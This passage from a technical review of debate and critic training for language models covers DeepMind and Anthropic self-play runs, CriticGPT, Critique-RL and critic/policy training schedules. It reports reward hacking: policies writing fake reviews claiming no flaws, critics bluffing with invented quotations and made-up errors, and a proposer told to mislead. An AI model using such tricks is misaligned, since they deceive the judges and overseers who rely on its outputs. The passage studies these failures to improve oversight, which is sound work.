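*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) describes training a version of the language model Claude 2 by self-play. The task used reading-comprehension questions about long passages from the QuALITY dataset, with two possible answers to each question. The model read the passage and wrote an argument for each answer, without seeing the argument for the other side. A judge that could not read the passage then scored each answer. The argument for answer A earned A's score minus B's, and the argument for B earned B's score minus A's.

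The debater learned to win more often, but its skill had no strong effect on the judge's accuracy. The judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7% over 50 training steps because Radhakrishnan was also training the judge on the correct answers. The judge was much less accurate when one debater had a much higher Elo rating than the other. This is direct evidence for the 2018 argument that the players should be evenly matched, although every player was a version of the same model.

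A year later, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reported a gain in judge accuracy that came from the debaters. The researchers used the same reading test, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 debater and a judge based on GPT-4-Turbo, and they let each side read the other's opening speech before giving its second. They trained the debater with a form of direct preference optimisation, which shows a model two texts and shifts it toward the better one. At each of the debater's turns, they sampled two speeches for the same side, continued the debate to the end from each, and compared how confident the judge was in that side. Because both speeches defended the same answer, the method kept the two sides' rewards separate.

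After training, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate on 433 test questions. Training a model to persuade the judge without an opponent produced no such gain, and that model seems to have learned tricks that worked mainly on its own judge. When the researchers showed the debaters' arguments to an untrained GPT-4o, its rankings of the debaters matched the training judge's almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.98). For the models trained without an opponent, the correlation was 0.51.

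However, refutation had little to do with the improvement. The judge was right 77% of the time after a debate and 75% of the time after reading two one-sided cases whose writers had never seen each other's arguments. The judge was also as accurate after debates with one round of speeches, in which neither debater could respond to the other, as after debates with two. The debaters had learned to quote the story more, using 96% more quoted words than before training. Quotes help a judge who can't read the story, but debate relies on one player exposing the other's mistake.

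Both projects assigned the debaters their sides, so the experiments could measure whether self-play helps a judge, but not whether it improves the answers a model chooses to give.

### Google DeepMind's runs on mathematics

Kenton and colleagues tested this by letting the proposer choose its answer. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class and used the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. They trained the model on half of a private collection of problems and tested it on the other half. They used the reference answers to measure accuracy but kept them out of the debate training.

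When the judge solved the validation problems itself, it got 66.7% right. The policy started slightly below this level and soon passed it during training. The researchers chose a judge roughly equal to the starting policy because they expect developers to use each generation of models to supervise the next.

Both players reason privately before writing a response, and the judge and the opponent see only the response. The critic's response is limited to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. The algorithm varies and trains only one turn per problem, so each reward goes to the right role. About half of each batch trains the proposer and half trains the critic. When the answer is the turn that varies, each version of it gets a single new critique from the current policy, so its score depends partly on how good that critique happens to be. The judge's eight votes reduce the noise from the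 judge but not from sampling only one critique.

The researchers compared debate with ordinary RLAIF, using the same judge, and with RLVR, which they treated as an approximate ceiling.

| Training method | Runs | Peak validation accuracy | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF, no critic | 3 | 72.6% | 71.7% |
| Debate, one critique | 4 | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| RLVR, reference answers | 1 | 77.3% | 75.9% |

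Debate's peak accuracy was 2.1 percentage points above RLAIF's, closing about 45% of the gap to RLVR. Kenton and colleagues put more weight on what happened after the peak. Accuracy levelled off under debate, but under RLAIF it fell while the reward kept rising. A developer without reference answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and stop the run there, so a method that holds its accuracy is more useful than one that reaches a good score only briefly.

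The researchers also tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how well its verdicts agree with the truth. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no relationship. In the notation used earlier, where the judge rejects wrong answers at rate $d$ and right ones at rate $f$,

$$\text{MCC}=(d-f)\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{q(1-q)}},$$

where $p$ is the share of answers that are right and $q$ is the share that the judge accepts. The MCC is therefore zero exactly when honesty stops paying. Under RLAIF it fell steadily, and under debate it stayed stable for much longer.

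### What the players learned to write

When trained without a critic, the policy learned to add reviews to its own solutions, written as if by the judge or the absent critic. About 90% of its solutions included such reviews by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. During training, the judge's written verdicts shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

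One of the published examples concerns a secretary with a pile of letters. During the day, the boss puts nine numbered letters on the pile in order, and the secretary always types the top one. At lunch, a colleague learns only that letter 8 is done. How many typing orders are possible for the afternoon? The policy assumed that letter 9 arrives next and gets typed first, so that only the leftovers among letters 1 to 7 matter, and it answered $2^7=128$. But letter 9 may already be done by lunch, or it may arrive at any point in the afternoon. If $k$ of the first seven letters are left, there are $k+2$ possibilities for letter 9, and the correct total is

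$$\sum_{k=0}^{7}\binom{7}{k}(k+2)=704.$$

The solution also included claims that the critic could find no flaws and that the judge would find the logic easy to follow. The judge repeated the argument approvingly and accepted 128.

Such tricks work on many problems because the judge has much the same weaknesses from one question to the next. Kenton and colleagues found that reward from the judge carried over to new problems better than reward from an answer checker. The difference grew when they trained on only a fifth of the problems. Learning to convince a judge seems to generalise more easily than learning mathematics, so a few problems on which cheating works could change a model's behaviour on many others.

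In the debate runs, the proposer did not use these tricks, although it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem faulty. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely later. It learned to point out steps that the proposer had skipped or failed to justify, which often convinced the judge. It also learned to quibble about the wording of the problem, such as whether a number had to be real, which won a vote or two but seldom a majority. Critics prompted to confirm correct solutions ended up behaving the same way as critics prompted to argue against every solution, because the reward mattered more than the prompt.

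At its best, the critic worked as intended in the 2018 proposal. In another published example, the proposer had to minimise the product of two sums that add up to 8. It worked out that one sum could not be below about 3.62 and assumed the sum could equal that number. The critic objected that at exactly that value, the relevant cubic equation has only one real solution, whereas the problem requires three. The judge checked this and agreed, without having to find the correct minimum itself.

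Some flaws are less decisive, because the judge rules on whether the final answer is correct, and a solution can contain a bad step and still end with the right number. When the critic finds such a step, the judge may have to solve the problem itself before ruling. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this removes some of debate's theoretical advantage, which is that the judge needs to check only one disputed step.

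Two ways of helping the judge without an opponent both did worse than plain RLAIF. Showing the judge two solutions and asking for the better one led to faster hacking, since the judge often preferred a solution for reasons unrelated to correctness. Making the policy write short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy and made the later decline worse. So the benefit of debate doesn't come simply from giving the judge something to compare or a tidier text to read.

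### Had the players stopped learning?

A stable win rate in self-play is hard to interpret. The players may have stopped improving, be improving at the same pace, or be cycling through the same strategies. To distinguish these cases, researchers took a debate run with a 100-word limit and matched each player against versions of its opponent from 5% of the run earlier and 5% later.

Newer proposers did better against a fixed critic until about 40% of the way through training, and newer critics did better against a fixed proposer for roughly the first 25%. After those points, neither player improved consistently. Validation accuracy also levelled off about 40% of the way through training.

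If the players had been circling, each new version should have kept beating the opponent's recent versions, because exploiting them drives the cycle. The researchers saw no clear sign of this. They tested only one of their debate runs, and this kind of test could miss very slow drift. Still, the result is reasonable evidence that self-play stabilized, which Irving and colleagues had worried might not happen.

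It leveled off below the RLVR ceiling, and the researchers don't know why. They do know that the critic could have improved further, because in a separate test the same model learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones when trained on reference answers.

### How firm the comparison is

Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that debate's peak accuracy is higher than RLAIF's, but they warn that this figure is overconfident because they treated every attempt at a problem as an independent trial. Attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent trials would.

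The small number of runs is another limit. The three RLAIF runs used different random seeds. The four debate runs used different settings (three word limits and one prompt variant), and the researchers pooled them after checking that they behaved alike. Even if all four debate runs beat all three RLAIF runs, luck alone would produce that ordering one time in 35. That would be good evidence, but well short of 99.87%.

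The 45% figure is less reliable because it is the ratio of two small differences, and the ceiling comes from a single RLVR run. Debate would have closed 37% of the gap if RLVR's true peak were one percentage point higher, and 57% if it were one point lower.

A bigger problem is that the debate runs learned more slowly. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two players stable, and only half of each batch trained the answers. If the weights move in proportion to the learning rate and to the proposer's share of the batch, each step changed the answering behaviour about an eighth as much as in RLAIF. Under RLAIF, 90% of solutions contained fake reviews by the time the run was 30% complete. At an eighth of that speed, the run would end before reaching that point.

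Some of debate's apparent resistance to hacking could therefore come from slower training, which would only delay the hacking. Debate's higher peak suggests that delay isn't the whole explanation, because slower training should postpone the peak without raising it. But a lower learning rate can sometimes improve results on its own. An RLAIF run with the same reduced learning rate would show how much of the benefit came from the critic.

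### A weaker judge and a rebuttal

The researchers next made the judge's job harder by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its verdict to fewer than fifty words, so it could probably no longer solve the problems on its own. Then they compared three formats: the answer alone, the answer with a critique, and the answer with a critique and the proposer's rebuttal.

The judge stayed most reliable in the format with a rebuttal, less reliable with only a critique, and least reliable with the answer alone. Validation accuracy followed the same order. With the rebuttal, accuracy almost matched the ordinary judge's accuracy with a single critique. In preliminary runs with the ordinary judge, the rebuttal made no difference, presumably because one critique was enough to keep that judge reliable.

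This comparison is also relevant to the worry about learning rates. Both debate formats train two roles, but adding a rebuttal leaves an even smaller share of the batch for the opening answer, so slower learning could still explain part of the longer format's advantage. With the longer format, however, the judge's verdicts were better from early on and also deteriorated more slowly.

The arguments were poor. When the proposer could not reply, the critic mostly bluffed, inventing quotations from the solution or claiming that the proposer had misread the question, and the weakened judge often believed it. The critic's valid objections were mainly about copying mistakes. When the proposer could reply, it used bold type, capital letters and accusations against the critic. Even so, the judge focused more on the mathematics, and the opening answers improved.

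A rebuttal adds an argument and also gives the proposer the last word, and these runs can't show which of the two helped. Bluffing is riskier for the critic if the proposer can point out that a quotation is fake. But a judge that tends to believe whoever spoke last would also reject fewer correct answers when the proposer speaks last, even if the rebuttal contained nothing useful.

### Players with orders to mislead

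In another set of runs, the proposer was prompted to give a wrong answer and make it convincing. Accuracy started much lower than with the ordinary prompt, and early in training the proposer sometimes revealed this instruction, once writing "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". After about 20% of the training, it had learned to ignore the prompt. It then solved the problems normally and reached about the same peak accuracy.

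The recovery happened with and without a critic, so debate can't explain it. As before, debate led to a higher peak and a more reliable judge. The model probably recovered because even a misled judge accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, and a capable model can and does find it easier to be right than to defend a planted error.

With the weakened judge, the researchers also told the critic to mislead by defending wrong answers and attacking right ones. The critic made up arithmetic errors, and training did not correct this. The judge became less reliable, but the proposer's peak accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary debate. Apparently a proposer can keep learning from a rather dishonest critic, as long as enough of the judge's verdicts still depend on whether the answer is right.

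Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test. Training can easily override a prompt, because the model can already solve the problems and only has to stop following an instruction. A model that had developed a habit of deception in earlier training might be much harder to correct.

### When the critic wins every debate

All of these results depend on the word limit. In preliminary runs without one, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because it had learned to exploit the judge's bias toward long texts. Kenton and colleagues report in their blog post that accuracy collapsed during training.

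Moving second gives the critic an advantage, since the proposer has to write a solution that survives attacks it hasn't seen. A moderate advantage does no harm, but if the critic makes the judge reject nearly everything, $d$ and $f$ both approach 1 and the margin between them disappears. No version of an answer then gets any votes, so the algorithm no longer favors the correct ones.

The critic's prompt states the word limit, and a penalty for exceeding it grows with the number of extra words. The limit doesn't apply to the critic's private reasoning, so the critic can search for a flaw at length but must describe it briefly. All three limits kept training stable. At 150 words, the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated the debate, but the proposer's accuracy held up.

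A 150-word limit may not leave enough room to explain a subtle error, especially to a weak judge. The researchers accept this drawback and think that, with current models and formats, debate training leads to judge hacking unless something restrains the players. They also tried allowing draws, but those runs did no better than RLAIF.

If the critic dominated completely, a developer could notice without reference answers, because its win rate would be close to 100%. Milder hacking is harder to spot, since a critic that wins 60% of its debates may be exposing real errors or may be bluffing well. The researchers could tell that their limits worked because they had reference answers, which nobody has for the questions that debate is meant for.

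### More accurate answers, worse verdicts

Kenton and colleagues compare their results with those of Wells and colleagues (2026), who ran similar experiments at about the same time. Wells and colleagues saw the critic hack the judge while the proposer's answers improved. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model, on hard questions from a standard mathematics test, with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. They describe the debate runs as self-play and name only the Qwen model for both debaters, which implies that the debaters shared weights.

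The debates followed two formats. In the shorter one, the critic responds to the answer and the judge decides. In the longer one, the proposer replies and the critic speaks again before the judge decides. With the weak judge, accuracy in both formats fell between the results of training without a critic and those of RLVR, as in the Google DeepMind runs.

But in the longer format, the judge's verdicts got much worse after the first 50 steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct answers. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in strong language, calling it incomplete or far below the standard of a proof. It also learned to call the solution correct in its first turn and attack it in its last, when the proposer could no longer reply. A stronger judge also gave in, but more slowly.

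The answers could keep improving under such a judge because the margin $d-f$ stays positive as long as the judge rejects wrong answers more often than right ones, even if it rejects most of the right ones. The incentive to answer correctly disappears only when the critic wins every time, which may have happened when Kenton and colleagues ran debates without a word limit.

The two projects differ in other ways that could explain why their judges behaved differently. Wells and colleagues allowed critiques of up to 768 tokens (pieces of words), several times the longest limit that Kenton and colleagues used. The model that Wells and colleagues trained could also solve most of the questions before training. Kenton and colleagues think this is why its private reasoning was limited in length, to leave room for improvement. Part of the rise in accuracy may therefore come from the model learning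 to reason within that limit. The published curves also come from a single random seed, and more work went into the debate prompts than into the prompts for the version without a critic.

Wells and colleagues blame the hacking on the format, which rewards the critic for rejecting every answer and lets it speak last. They suggest penalising the critic when the proposer can show that an objection is spurious, or having both players write their final statements at the same time. Google DeepMind's weakened-judge runs offer some support for changing who speaks last. In those runs, the proposer got the extra turn and the judge became more reliable. In the longer format used by Wells and colleagues, the critic spoke last and the judge came to reject correct answers.

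## How is a separate critic trained?

In self-play debate, the critic learns only from the judge's verdict. A developer who trains a critic separately can reward it for anything measurable, such as finding a bug someone planted in a program. Different rewards require different labels, and a critic can earn any of these rewards without helping the judge.

| What earns the reward | Labels needed | How to score well without being useful |
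|---|---|---|
| A critique that people rate highly | Human ratings of critiques | Make confident complaints that raters can't check |
| Finding a planted error | A record of each planted error | List every conceivable fault, or learn only the kinds of error that people plant |
| A better revised answer | An answer check on the revision | Object to everything and let the policy sort it out |
| Classifying the answer correctly | An answer check on the original | Give the right verdict with an empty or false explanation |
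| The judge rejecting the answer | None | Bluff |
| The judge reaching the correct verdict | An answer check on the original | Win a true verdict with a false argument |

### Human ratings and planted bugs

OpenAI built CriticGPT to help the people who rate ChatGPT's code. Their ratings supply the reward in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) started CriticGPT from the same checkpoint as ChatGPT, then trained it separately. It reads a programming question and an answer, quotes suspicious lines and comments on each one.

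In one example, a function must open only files inside the directory "/safedir". The answer checks whether the file's path starts with that text. CriticGPT's critique correctly identifies a security hole, since files in a directory whose name begins the same way would also pass. The same critique also lists read-only access as a flaw, although the question requires only reading.

The training has four steps:

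1. The critic writes several critiques of each answer.
2. Contractors score each critique from 1 to 7 on several questions, including whether it misses a severe problem, contains a nitpick or reports a fake problem, and how good it is overall.
3. A reward model, which is a network that predicts people's ratings, learns from the overall rankings.
4. Reinforcement learning trains the critic to write critiques that the reward model scores highly.

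The ratings are the weak point. McAleese and colleagues found that contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques of ordinary code was better. Raters respond to style, struggle to check obscure claims and may not notice a serious bug that the critique missed. A critic could therefore get a high rating for a confident complaint about a library the rater has never used.

To make the ratings more reliable, the researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers. The contractors described each bug as they would in a code review, and were asked to check that an existing critic missed it at least once in three attempts. Each contractor then ranked three model-written critiques alongside their own description. CriticGPT's reward was still a predicted human rating, but the rater knew about at least one bug that a good critique should mention. In a comparison that used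 GPT-4 instead of human raters, critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse on both planted and natural bugs.

On code with planted bugs, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. On natural bugs, which an earlier rater had caught, they preferred CriticGPT's critiques 63% of the time. The human critics had a median of five years of Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each critique. By a naive extrapolation, matching CriticGPT on planted bugs just by using a larger model would have taken about 30 times as much pre-training compute.

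CriticGPT also learned not to report many kinds of error that were rare among the planted bugs, which is a predictable drawback of the method. The planted bugs were harder to spot and more severe on average than the natural ones, so a critic could become very good at finding bugs that people plant while missing some that models produce.

### Bugs caught and bugs invented

A critique that makes more claims is more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include an invented one. Given a longer critique, a trusting judge would reject more wrong answers but also more right ones, so the extra claims help only if $d$ rises by more than $f$.

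McAleese and colleagues control this trade-off with a search. They force the critic to start by quoting part of the answer, sample four continuations and keep the two that the reward model scores highest. They then force another quotation, sample four continuations from each of the two, and repeat until they have 28 critiques. The final choice maximises

$$R+\lambda n,$$

where $R$ is the reward model's score, $n$ is the number of quoted passages and $\lambda$ sets how much length counts. Suppose a critique with two comments scores 1.0 and one with five comments scores 0.4. The search picks the longer critique if $\lambda$ is above 0.2. A developer can change $\lambda$ without retraining the critic.

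The researchers did not know which setting would produce the best training data, because finding out would have required a separate RLHF run for each setting. CriticGPT invented fewer bugs than ChatGPT but many more than people did. People who edited its critiques invented fewer bugs than CriticGPT alone and missed fewer problems than people working without help. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) acknowledges that raters sometimes made labelling mistakes after seeing an invented bug. A later study of automated code review, *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), reports a false-alarm rate with every figure for bugs found.

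The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called flawless, most of which was not code. When the critic reported a problem, a second person agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second raters lowered the rating by a similar amount for only 6% of the answers first rated flawless. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers the critic flagged, and poor critiques may have swayed some reviewers. Still, the critic seems to have helped people find answers worth rechecking.

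In a test closer to debate, McAleese and colleagues showed contractors two solutions to a hard programming-contest problem and gave them 20 minutes to pick the one that passed the tests, without running any code. Critiques from an early version of the critic gave no significant help. The researchers suspect that the critic had too little compute, because they had sampled many solutions to find one that worked but gave the critic a single attempt at each critique. CriticGPT was better than people at finding planted bugs, but there is no good evidence that it made judges more accurate on hard problems. The researchers also did not train a policy on the improved ratings to see whether it wrote better code.

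OpenAI has since trained a code reviewer that can search a whole repository and run programs. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, say that CriticGPT shaped their methods but was not suitable for practical use. They put precision before the number of bugs found, since developers ignore a reviewer that raises too many false alarms. If a finding is correct with probability $p$, they want to maximise

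$$pS-V-(1-p)F,$$

where $S$ is what a correct finding saves, $V$ is the cost of checking it and $F$ is the damage from a false alarm. With $S=10$, $V=1$ and $F=5$, a comment is worth making only if $p$ is above 0.4. The ordinary debate reward has no such threshold. A critic that would otherwise lose the verdict gains from an invented flaw whenever there is any chance that the judge believes it.

Developers changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This suggests that many comments were useful, but if OpenAI used the rate as a reward, the reviewer could raise it by requesting small, harmless edits.

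Trębacz and colleagues distinguish this reviewer from the automated checks that reward a code generator during training. They say those checks may be oversensitive, because catching errors matters more there than avoiding false alarms. Judged by $d-f$, oversensitivity is reasonable until the extra false alarms cancel out the extra errors caught. The reviewer has dedicated training but shares its weights with the code generator, because both are the same underlying model given different tasks.

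### Rewarding the revised answer

A developer can avoid human ratings by judging a critique by the revision it leads to. The policy answers a question, the critic comments, the policy revises its answer, and a program checks the revision. This works for mathematics and code, but the questions that debate is meant for would need a substitute for the program's check.

*Critique-RL*, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, tested this kind of reward. The researchers froze a 3-billion-parameter answering model and trained a critic of the same size on grade-school mathematics. They tried three versions of the reward:

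- **Final correctness:** 1 if the revised answer is right and 0 otherwise.
- **Improvement:** the correctness of the revised answer minus that of the original.
- **Correction:** 1 for turning a wrong answer into a right one, 0.2 for keeping a right answer right, and 0 if the revision is wrong.

With final correctness or improvement as the reward, the critic became too cautious. It spoiled fewer right answers but did little to fix wrong ones. With the correction reward, it fixed more wrong answers but put more right ones at risk. Each reward made the critic better at judging one kind of answer, right or wrong, and worse at judging the other.

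The original answer is fixed before the critic writes, so subtracting its correctness from the final answer's correctness changes the reward of every possible critique of that answer by the same amount. Rewarding improvement instead of final correctness therefore changes the noise in training but not the expected gradient.

A hypothetical example shows why the critic learns so little from these rewards about which answers are right. Suppose 70% of the policy's answers are right. When the critic objects, the policy keeps a right answer 95% of the time and fixes a wrong one 20% of the time. When the critic approves, the policy keeps its answer.

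| What the critic does | Critic's verdicts that are right | Revised answers that are right | Average correction reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves every answer | 70% | 70% | 0.140 |
| Objects to every answer | 30% | 72.5% | 0.193 |
| Objects only to wrong answers | 100% | 76% | 0.200 |

A critic that objects to everything gets more reward than one that approves everything, even though its verdicts are much worse. Under the correction reward, it gets almost as much as a perfect critic, because the penalty for turning a right answer wrong is only 0.2, while the reward for turning a wrong answer right is 1. The critic can object to everything because the policy keeps most of its right answers anyway. A debate judge weaker than the policy can't be relied on to reject mistaken objections in the same way.

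*PreciseCoder* (2026) found a similar problem in models that find and repair bugs themselves. Before training, a 4-billion-parameter model left correct code alone 30.6% of the time. Training it only on whether the repaired program passed its tests lowered the rate to 19.3%. A reward that went beyond test results raised it to 48.0%, even though the training data contained no correct code.

### Classification first

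To fix this, *Critique-RL* trains the critic in two stages. In the first, the critic judges each step of a solution and then the final answer. It earns 1 if its final verdict matches the answer check and 0 otherwise, whatever the policy does next. In the second stage, the critic's objective is

$$r_{\text{refine}}+\beta_1 r_{\text{dis}}-\beta_2\,\text{KL}.$$

Here $r_{\text{refine}}$ rewards a correct revision, and $r_{\text{dis}}$ continues to reward a correct verdict. The last term uses KL divergence to penalise the critic when its outputs drift from those of the version from the end of the first stage. The constants $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set the relative weights of these terms.

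The researchers compared this with CTRL, an earlier method that rewards only the revision. These are the results for an answering model and critic with 7 billion parameters each, on three mathematics tests:

| Test | Accuracy, no critic | Accuracy, CTRL | Accuracy, Critique-RL | Correct verdicts, CTRL | Correct verdicts, Critique-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 45.74% | 53.86% | 58.40% | 71.42% | 85.20% |
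| GSM8K | 75.66% | 81.35% | 87.72% | 83.44% | 90.43% |
| AQuA | 63.39% | 64.96% | 65.75% | 71.66% | 78.09% |

Critique-RL raised accuracy by an average of 9.02 percentage points compared with using no critic. CTRL raised it by an average of 5.13 points, so the two-stage training was responsible for roughly 3.9 points of Critique-RL's gain. On two tests that the critic had not trained on, Critique-RL raised accuracy by an average of 5.70 points.

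Having no critic is a weak baseline because the answering model gets only one attempt. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the answering model brought its MATH accuracy to 49.78%, and a majority vote over 12 of its answers brought this to 56.75%. SCoRe, which trains a single model to correct its own answers, reached 56.52%. Critique-RL scored highest at 58.40%, with its answering model frozen while the critic trained, but it led majority voting and SCoRe by less than two percentage points.

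Both stages improve accuracy. With the 3-billion-parameter models on MATH, accuracy was 48.6% after both stages, 45.9% after the first alone and 47.6% after the second alone. The share of correct verdicts rose from 78.7% to 82.8% during the second stage, but fell to 77.7% when the researchers removed that stage's verdict reward and drift penalty. Apparently, learning to give useful advice also helps a critic recognise wrong answers, as long as training continues to reward correct verdicts.

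When the 7-billion-parameter critic advised a model ten times its size, accuracy rose by only 1.20 points on a set of 500 MATH problems and by about 2.1 points on TheoremQA, a harder test that includes physics and finance. The larger model got 21.38% of the TheoremQA questions right, so a critic that approved every answer would have judged 21.38% of them correctly, and one that rejected every answer would have judged 78.62% correctly. The critics that had learned only from revisions scored 21.13% and 21.38%, which suggests that they approved almost everything. Critique-RL's critic scored 46.63%, a large improvement but still below the score for rejecting everything.

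*ExecuCritic* (2026) rewards a code critic based on the results of running programs and reports no reward hacking, plausibly for that reason. Its method needs an executable test for every training problem, which rules out tasks such as writing documentation unless someone builds a substitute for the test. *Critique-RL* tried one such substitute on news summaries, using a reward model to score them. Training reduced the critic's average error in predicting the score from 2.77 to 0.98. This shows that the critic learned to match the reward model's scores, including any that were wrong.

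### Knowing the answer and convincing the judge

A critic that gives correct verdicts or helpful hints may still be unable to win an argument. The ordinary debate reward directly trains critics to win arguments and requires no labels, but in self-play, critics trained with it also learned to quibble and bluff.

Kenton and colleagues used reference answers to separate knowing whether a solution is right from persuading a judge. They froze the answering model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and trained only the critic, in two runs. In the run they call B-judge, the critic earned reward for correctly classifying each solution as right or wrong. In B-convince, it earned reward when the judge reached the correct verdict after reading its argument, so it had to defend right answers as well as attack wrong ones, unlike the critic in an ordinary debate.

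In B-judge, the critic learned to classify solutions well, including on validation problems. In B-convince, its reward rose only slowly. The researchers warn against comparing the two curves directly because the tasks differ. Still, the model could clearly recognise many wrong answers, and this was not enough to make it good at convincing the judge. Recognising a flaw and persuading a judge of it are separate skills, so a developer has to train and measure both.

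Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge may be part of the problem, because its feedback may be too noisy or it may be too slow to change its initial verdict. Noise alone could slow learning considerably. Suppose one critique of a wrong answer has a 35% chance of winning each vote and a better one has a 45% chance. If eight votes decide each critique's reward, the worse critique will still get the higher reward about a quarter of the time. A judge that resists changing its verdict would be a more serious problem, because if no argument changes its vote, every critique gets the same reward and the critic learns nothing.

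Critics can also catch bugs that a classifier misses. McAleese and colleagues trained classifiers to tell code with planted bugs from sound code. In the tenth of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time. One reason may be that a critic can examine the code line by line as it writes, while the classifier gives only a single score. A critic can also make several guesses in one critique, so some of the 54% may be lucky guesses.

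The result from B-judge suggests a training order similar to Critique-RL's. A developer could first teach the critic to classify answers, then reward it for bringing the judge to the correct verdict while still checking the critic's own verdict. The reward would then not favour false verdicts, but the critic could still use a fabricated quotation to convince the judge that a wrong answer is wrong, since the verdict would be correct.

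### Choosing the critic's data, size and reward

A dedicated critic has a practical advantage: a developer can choose its training data, size and reward independently of the policy's. Contractors inserted flaws into CriticGPT's training data, so it was trained on far more flawed code than ChatGPT normally would be. Training the deployed model on that much flawed code could affect its other behaviour, but a separate critic is used only for critique.

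In *Steer, Don't Solve*, Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026) show that a small critic can be useful. They trained critics with 4 and 8 billion parameters to advise larger coding agents, which are models that edit software over many steps. Every five or ten steps, the critic reads the agent's recent work, reports major errors such as repeating a failed command, and suggests a direction. The researchers told it not to write the code or commands itself.

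The researchers first trained the small critics to imitate Claude Opus 4.6, but much of the critics' advice was vague. In a sample of 132 critiques, 67% of those from the larger model were both correct and specific, compared with 29% of those from the small critic. The researchers then had the 4-billion-parameter critic write ten critiques at a time, and a judge model picked the best and worst for correctness and clarity. Training on these pairs improved the results for all six agents the researchers tested. The reward is again a rating, but it comes from a model instead of a person.

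The trained critics raised the six frozen agents' success rates on real software problems by 5.6 to 16.0 percentage points. For one agent, GPT-OSS-20B, the average cost per problem fell from \$0.07 to \$0.03 because it needed fewer steps. Using Opus as the critic raised another agent's success rate from 8.8% to 26.8%, but the cost rose from \$0.05 to \$0.28. As with the weak critics discussed earlier, we can learn little about debate from these results, because in debate the proposer argues back.

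A developer can also test a separate critic before it influences the policy. The developer can measure how many planted errors the critic finds, how often it objects to correct answers, and whether its arguments make a judge more accurate, then freeze the version that passes. The same tests work on a critic that shares the policy's weights, but the next update to the policy may change the results.

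There is some evidence that such tests carry over from one policy to another. *A-ProS* (2026) compared several critics on problems from the ICPC World Finals, a programming contest for university students. The critics ranked in the same order whether GPT-4 or GPT-5 wrote the programs, but the relative difference between the best and worst was 22.6% with GPT-4 and 5.9% with GPT-5. A test on an older policy might therefore identify the best critic for a newer one but overestimate how much the choice matters.

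## How can a separate critic keep up with a policy that keeps changing?

A separate critic that does well on the policy's current answers may do badly on later ones. The critic was trained on answers from an older version of the policy, and the policy has since earned reward for wrong answers the critic missed. A developer can keep retraining the critic, but two models that keep adapting to each other may never converge.

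### A critic that stays still

Suppose a policy makes two kinds of error, arithmetic slips and unjustified assumptions. With the critic's help, the judge rejects 90% of the answers that contain slips but only 20% of those that rest on a bad assumption. At first, 80% of the wrong answers contain slips, so the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects is

$$d=0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.2=0.76.$$

A wrong answer with a slip earns an average reward of 0.1, while one with a bad assumption earns 0.8, so training removes the slips much faster than the bad assumptions. Once 80% of the remaining wrong answers rest on bad assumptions, $d$ has fallen to $0.2\times0.9+0.8\times0.2=0.34$.

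The critic catches each kind of error as well as before, and only the mix of errors has changed. If the developer tests it on answers saved from the start of training, $d$ will still be 0.76. The fall in $d$ shows up only on fresh answers, which someone has to label. The policy also gains little reward by improving further. If the judge accepts 90% of right answers, a right answer earns only 0.1 more than one with a bad assumption.

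Besides freezing the critic or retraining it at intervals, a developer can train it alongside the policy in two ways. In alternating training, the policy and the critic take very short turns, as short as one update each. In simultaneous training, both learn from the same batch of debates, as in the self-play runs of Kenton and colleagues. Retraining at intervals, with long turns for each player, lets the developer test each new critic before the policy trains against it. Simultaneous training leaves no pause for testing, but it keeps the critic from falling far behind.

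### The schedules in a toy game

The game $J=xy$ from the discussion of self-play, in which the proposer adjusts $x$ and the critic adjusts $y$, shows how much the schedule can matter. If both players move at once with step size $\eta$, the updates are

$$x\leftarrow x+\eta y,\qquad y\leftarrow y-\eta x.$$

and the players spiral away from the balance point at zero. With $\eta=0.1$, their distance from it grows by a factor of about 1.005 each time, or 1.64 after 100 steps.

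Now let the critic wait for the proposer's move and respond to the new value $x'$:

$$x'=x+\eta y,\qquad y'=y-\eta x'.$$

The quantity $x^2+\eta xy+y^2$ then never changes, because its values before and after the two moves both equal $x'^2-\eta x'y+y^2$. The players therefore stay on a fixed ellipse around the balance point, without spiraling outward or ever reaching it.

Longer turns are riskier. If each player takes $k$ steps while the other stands still, the result is the same as alternating with one step of size $k\eta$, and the ellipse exists only while $k\eta$ is below 2. With $\eta=0.1$, turns of 20 steps or more make the players drift apart. The table starts from $x=0$ and $y=1$, a distance of 1:

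| Schedule | Distance from the balance point |
|---|---|
| Critic frozen, proposer takes 100 steps | 10.05 at the end |
| Turns of 25 steps, four turns each | About 382 at the end |
| Turns of 10 steps | Always between 1 and 1.41 |
| Turns of one step | Always between 0.98 and 1.03 |
| Both move at once, 100 steps | 1.64 at the end |

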